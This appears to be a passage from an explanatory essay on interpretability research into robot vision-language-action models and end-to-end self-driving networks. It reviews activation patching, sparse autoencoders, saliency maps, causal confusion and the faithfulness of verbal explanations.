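In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five VLAs and a sixth policy that takes no instructions. The models have 80 million to 7 billion weights, and the study covers more than 420,000 attempts at tasks, nearly all in simulation. After training on examples from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, VLAs succeed in over 90% of attempts at those tasks. But other researchers found that moving the objects slightly causes a sharp drop in success. Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether the models find the object or repeat a movement to where it used to be.

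Researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and copied them into the model at every step of another task in a different scene. For π0.5, a VLA with about 3 billion weights, the robot's movements matched the recorded task rather than the current one 99.6% of the time, and it completed the current task in only 2.6% of attempts. The robot moved to where the objects had been in the recorded scene. The movements matched the recorded task only 52.1% of the time for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. These figures exclude near ties, which are rare for π0.5 but make up 60% of the steps for another model, X-VLA.

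The copied activations made a real robot arm running π0.5 carry out the recorded task in 26 of 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. After the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with copied activations still went to the old position all 50 times, even if nothing was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why they fail when objects move. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The copied activations came from layers 16 and 17 of an action expert with 18 layers, so the network had little computation left to account for the new scene, and copying them is close to replaying the movement. Without copied activations, the real arm went to the displaced object. This suggests that earlier parts of the model work out coordinates from the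 image and that the late layers only carry out the movement. The failures in simulation may then come from the earlier parts, which this experiment bypasses.

A probe on each VLA's activations could identify the kind of instruction the model had received with over 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. An empty instruction reduced its success from 92.6% to 5.8% in scenes that allowed several goals, but only from 91.0% to 31.6% in scenes where the goal was easier to guess. The models represent the instruction and use it mainly when the image leaves the goal open, though this varies a great deal between models. In the easier scenes, one model still succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction, and another always failed.

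The robot experiments also show that an accurate description of a network's activity can omit information the network needs to act. A sparse autoencoder trained on averages over π0.5's 50 action positions reproduced more than 95% of the variation in those averages. When the researchers put its output back into the model, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, gripping it and finishing the task. Sparse autoencoders trained on each position separately preserved most of the behaviour, but in 28 to 92% of the cases tested, removing a single latent had no effect on success, probably because several latents serve the same function.

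In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues changed how fast a robot moved and how high it lifted things by fixing the values of selected neurons. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) found that robots failed more often when latents linked to particular events in a task were suppressed. These edits show that some parts of the models affect speed, height or success, much as the cheese channels affect where the maze agent goes, but they don't show how the models get from an image to a movement.

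It is harder to say how long an explanation of a VLA should be. A conventional program that puts an object in a basket can be short if it is given their positions, because engineers know the geometry of the arm, but nobody has a short program that can find any named object in a camera image. The length of the explanation also depends on how much the policy has memorised. One paper cited in the study of event-linked latents says that robot diffusion policies, another common type, memorise actions, and proposes using a simple lookup table instead.

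More recent work looks for the causes of individual failures. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses a dictionary of 2,048 latents, trained on 500 attempts, to look for patterns associated with success and failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) has a similar aim. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses patching to study where π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T process changes in wording. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had examined this systematically before. Researchers can say where some VLAs represent the goal and the coordinates of a movement, but they don't yet have a step-by-step account comparable to the one for Sokoban.

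## What has been found inside networks that drive

Nobody knows a short program for driving a car. Breadth-first search fits in nine lines partly because its input is already a list of free squares. Driving software has to find the road, the other vehicles and the traffic lights in camera images, and then may have to apply many small rules, most of them rarely needed. Networks that drive therefore show how much researchers can explain when the task is complicated.

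### Hand-written driving software

Tesla has given a rough idea of how long hand-written driving software can be. In version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving system, one neural network for city streets replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code", according to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the same figure for version 11 during a demonstration reported by InsideEVs, and said there was "basically none of that in version 12".

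At 40 characters per line, 300,000 lines come to about 96 million bits, more than 40,000 times the length of the maze program. The shortest program that drives equally well is probably much shorter, because programmers add comments, use long names and leave old code in place.

But the count also omits the weights of the neural networks that version 11 already used to interpret camera images. It is therefore closer to a conditional complexity, the length of a driving program that can use networks that already recognise roads and cars. The count also covers only city streets. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla didn't switch entirely to an end-to-end network until the end of September 2024, months after it had done so for city driving.

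The figure also applies only to version 11's standard of driving. Inverse notes that the system remained at Level 2, which requires a person to supervise it. Even after later improvements, crowd-sourced data reported by Fortune put city driving at about 40 miles between critical interventions, up from 21. Driving without supervision is at least as complex, and probably much more complex.

The old code doesn't explain the new network either. During the demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop completely. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop. A programmer can write a rule to stop at every stop sign, but a network that learns from human drivers may learn to roll past. Anyone who used the written rule to predict what the car would do there would have been wrong.

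### PilotNet and the pixels that affect steering

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that turns camera images into steering or a planned path. NVIDIA's PilotNet, an early example, has about 250,000 weights according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019). *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), which describes a later version, explains that the developers avoided hand-designed modules because information can get lost between them. The drawback is that engineers have no module outputs to check, such as a list of detected pedestrians.

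In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) tried to find out what PilotNet was using to steer. The network has nine layers: one that rescales the image in a fixed way, five convolutional layers, and three that combine the results into one number, 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and a straight road gives 0. PilotNet learned from single images, each paired with a human driver's steering at that moment. Its training data also included images that simulated a car that had drifted or turned out of its lane, paired with steering that would bring it back.

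To find the influential pixels, they worked backwards through the convolutional layers:

1. Average all the channels in each layer into one map.
2. Enlarge the last layer's map to the size of the map before it.
3. Multiply the two maps position by position.
4. Repeat with the next layer down until the result is as large as the image.

Suppose the last map has a value of 0.9 on the left of the image and 0.1 on the right, and the map before it has a value of 0.8 at both a lane line on the left and a tree on the right. Multiplying the maps gives 0.72 for the line and 0.08 for the tree, so only the line stands out. The result combines the general area from the last layers with the fine detail from the earlier ones.

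The method highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars, but not a line from a pedestrian crossing. On roads without markings, it highlighted parked cars or the grass at the edge. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, as far as the researchers knew, had never appeared in the training data.

They then tested whether these regions controlled the steering, which gives stronger evidence than the highlighted pictures. In 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions and a 30-pixel margin around them sideways, leaving everything else in place. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

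Even so, a map of influential pixels shows where the relevant information is, not what the network does with it. Imagine two steering networks. One aims for the midpoint between the lane lines, and the other aims for a point two metres to the left of the right-hand line. With positions in metres from the car, they behave like this:

| Left and right lines | Midpoint network aims for | Right-line network aims for |
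|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 3 (both shifted by 1) | 1 | 1 |
| −2 and 4 (a wider lane) | 1 | 2 |

Widening the lane can distinguish the two methods, but shifting both lines together can't. The highlighted map might not distinguish them either, because it depends only on the activations of the convolutional layers, not on the weights of the three layers that compute the steering. It could highlight the left-hand line even if those three layers ignored it.

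### A driving controller with 19 neurons

If the part of a network that computes steering is small enough, researchers can try to follow it neuron by neuron. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, built a controller with only 19 neurons and 253 connections, loosely based on the nervous system of the small worm *C. elegans*. It receives 32 numbers from a separate vision network and outputs a steering command.

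The 19 neurons consist of 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron (*Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, 2024). *Brain-Inspired Deep Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes how signals go from the inputs to the interneurons, then to the command neurons, where many connections form loops, and finally to the motor neuron, which sets the steering. The loops let earlier images affect the current decision. Differential equations describe how each neuron's activity changes over time, so its response depends on its recent activity as well as its current input.

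The network's only task was to keep a car in its lane. In IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), an announcement from one of the institutes involved, Hasani says that the researchers could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that the network focused on the kerb and the horizon.

However, the system has 75,000 trainable weights, and nearly all of them are in the vision network. Even with ten weights per connection, the controller would have only about 2,500. An account of the 19 neurons can start from the 32 numbers, but it doesn't explain how the vision network computes those numbers from an image or what each one means.

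Lane keeping is easy to control once the car's position is known. A simple hand-written controller needs only one line:

`steer = -a*offset - b*angle`

Here `offset` is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, `angle` is how far the car points away from the lane's direction, and `a` and `b` are constants. The difficult part is finding `offset` and `angle` in a camera image, at night, in rain or on a road without markings. So even when the controller is readable, most of the difficulty can remain in perception.

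The boundary between the two parts is also less clear than the diagram suggests. Lechner and colleagues trained the vision network and the controller together, so the vision network could learn to do some of the controller's work. If one of the 32 numbers already encoded "steer left", the controller would look simple because an earlier layer had made the decision. Bojarski and colleagues made the same point about PilotNet, where no layer marks where perception ends and control begins.

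The experiments also showed that accuracy on recorded drives doesn't guarantee good driving. An LSTM, a different network with a memory, matched human steering in recordings most closely, but Lechner and colleagues found that it didn't drive properly when they disturbed its input.

### Imitating a driver for the wrong reason

A network can match a human driver's actions by relying on an effect of those actions. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan and colleagues (2019) called this problem causal misidentification, also known as causal confusion. The usual example is a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

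Suppose the camera records ten images per second, and the driver brakes for two seconds in every forty. Braking then takes up 20 of every 400 images. A network could learn to brake whenever the light was on in the latest image. It would miss the first moment of braking, before the light comes on, and brake for one image too long at the end. With two mistakes in every 400 images, it would be 99.5% accurate.

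On the road, this network would never start braking on its own, because it brakes only when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car brakes. If something else applied the brakes, the network would keep them on indefinitely.

*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) uses probabilities to distinguish seeing the light on from switching it on. In the recordings, the probability of braking given that the light is on is close to 1. But if somebody switches on the light without touching the brakes, the probability that the driver brakes stays at its usual level, which is 5% in the example above.

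The driver might be braking for a pedestrian. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes such a hazard as a confounder, something that affects both the driver's braking and the dashboard light. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts the network that follows the light with a better one that looks for the pedestrian, and notes that more data can make imitation worse. If the first network's input had excluded the dashboard, it would have had to learn from the road.

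Testing a network on more recordings of the same kind doesn't show whether it relies on the light, since the light predicts braking in those too. Covering the light, or switching it on independently of braking, would show this. De Haan and colleagues saw evidence of causal misidentification in natural imitation tasks and proposed a remedy, but tested the remedy only in simpler, artificial settings.

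Hiding the dashboard wouldn't be enough for many driving models, because they also receive the car's recent speed and acceleration. A car that has been slowing down for the past second will probably keep slowing down, so a model can use past motion in place of the brake light. Studies cited in a 2026 paper on driving models found that models can do well on open-loop tests using past motion alone. These tests compare a model's planned path with a recording and never let the model drive.

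### Three latents that made a driving model bolder

Newer end-to-end models often score many possible paths and choose the best. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two research models of this kind, GTRS and iPad. They used the activations just before the scoring step, where the model has a separate list of numbers for each path. The dictionary for GTRS had 256 latents.

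To label the latents, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated each one most strongly and grouped latents that behaved alike. Some groups responded to junctions and lane markings, others to straight roads or to following another vehicle. Several latents detected a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

GTRS predicts separate scores for progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other requirements, so the researchers could measure which latents affect which score. They first estimated the effects from gradients, then checked the most promising latents one at a time with mean ablation.

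The latents for a car ahead affected every score Motzkus and Bernhard examined. They affected the collision scores much more for paths that would hit the car in front. One of them, latent 58, also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model learned to use a car close ahead as a clue, because it often means there is a junction or a red light.

This looks like a version of the brake-light problem inside a trained driving model, but the explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could test it by editing images so that the same car appears with and without a traffic light. The shortcut seems to do little harm on NAVSIM, the collection of recorded scenes used for evaluation, where GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights. It could matter more at a red light with no car in front.

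Disconnecting iPad's rear camera did not change the latents' activations, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the model's output back to that camera. The model had apparently learned not to use the camera, which an engineer would have no reason to suspect from the list of sensors alone.

Motzkus and Bernhard also removed three latents from GTRS. They chose latent 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and latents 59 and 71 because they correlated closely with it.

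| Measure | With all latents | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding collisions the car would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model, without a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the change more than made up for the performance lost by adding the autoencoder. In the examples shown, the altered model replaced fast, risky paths with more moderate ones. The three latents evidently encouraged bolder driving, at least in combination.

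But the improvement doesn't show that anyone understood the three latents. The researchers chose them for their effects on the scores, and a label such as "bold driving" would only restate those effects. Many other changes that made the car more cautious might also have improved safety and reduced progress. Removing random sets of three latents would show how unusual the result is.

### Red lights and route instructions

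In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a simpler model for this kind of study and trained it on 250,000 samples of recorded driving from Waymo. The model receives one image from the front camera, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

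The network combines all this information in one list of 384 activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations, with 384 latents of which 24 can be active at once, and looked for latents that tend to fire together. They found four groups, for slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, left turns and right turns. The most active group identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy.

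That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the instruction is one of the model's inputs. The groups show that this information is still present just before the model plans its paths, and that the dictionary represents it in an orderly way, but they don't show how the model determines where to turn.

To find out how much the image contributes, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the model with all three instructions and two histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in this layer's latents, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The model clearly uses the image, but about two thirds of the variation came from the instruction and the car's motion alone. These shares depend on the inputs tested, and a wider range of speeds could change them.

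Gagvani and colleagues then used an image editor to change single details, such as turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. They kept the instruction and past motion fixed, so any difference had to come from the image. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a complete stop. The editor sometimes altered other details too, so some of the measured changes may not come from the intended edit. In one scene, it deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign.

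If a latent rises when the light turns red and makes the car brake, raising it by hand should also cause braking. The researchers tested this on the latents that responded most to each edit. The effect on braking was in the expected direction in 61% of cases, when guessing would give about 50%. The correlation between a latent's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

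Some latents did much better. For example, raising latent 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where it was normally most active. But the overall correlation was weak, so a latent's response to a red light is a poor guide to its effect on the planned path. Labels based only on what activates a latent could therefore mislead engineers who want to change the car's behaviour.

The tests were also entirely open-loop. In real driving, a planned path changes the car's motion, which becomes part of the model's next input. The network in the brake-light example fails because of the same kind of loop, and these experiments couldn't reveal such a failure.

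Little work of this kind has been published. Motzkus and Bernhard knew of no comparable study of the concepts inside end-to-end driving models, and Gagvani and colleagues, writing three months later, also believed they were the first to apply these methods to such models. Both studies used research models rather than the software in commercial cars. They found latents for other vehicles, turns and braking, but neither study explains step by step how a model gets from an image to a path. Researchers have largely worked out the equivalent steps for the Sokoban network.

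### Explanations that driving models give in words

Some driving models also produce language. Gagvani and colleagues mention DriveLM and Alpamayo-R1, which use large models trained on images and text to answer questions about a scene. They also mention Hint-AD, which adds a language model to an existing driving network to produce descriptions aligned with that network's internal activations. Wayve, a British company that runs end-to-end models on public roads, presented LINGO-1, its own work on language for driving, in 2023.

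These answers are additional outputs and may not describe what caused the car's movements. A model could brake because the car was already slowing down and still produce the sentence "I am braking for the pedestrian", since human drivers often say this in similar scenes. That explanation would be plausible but wrong about the network, even if a good driver would have braked for the pedestrian.

Researchers can check this by editing the image. If they remove the pedestrian, keep the car's past motion the same, and the model still plans to brake, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for the decision. If the model no longer plans to brake, the pedestrian mattered, but researchers would still have to examine the activations and weights to find out how the model detected the pedestrian and how that led to braking.
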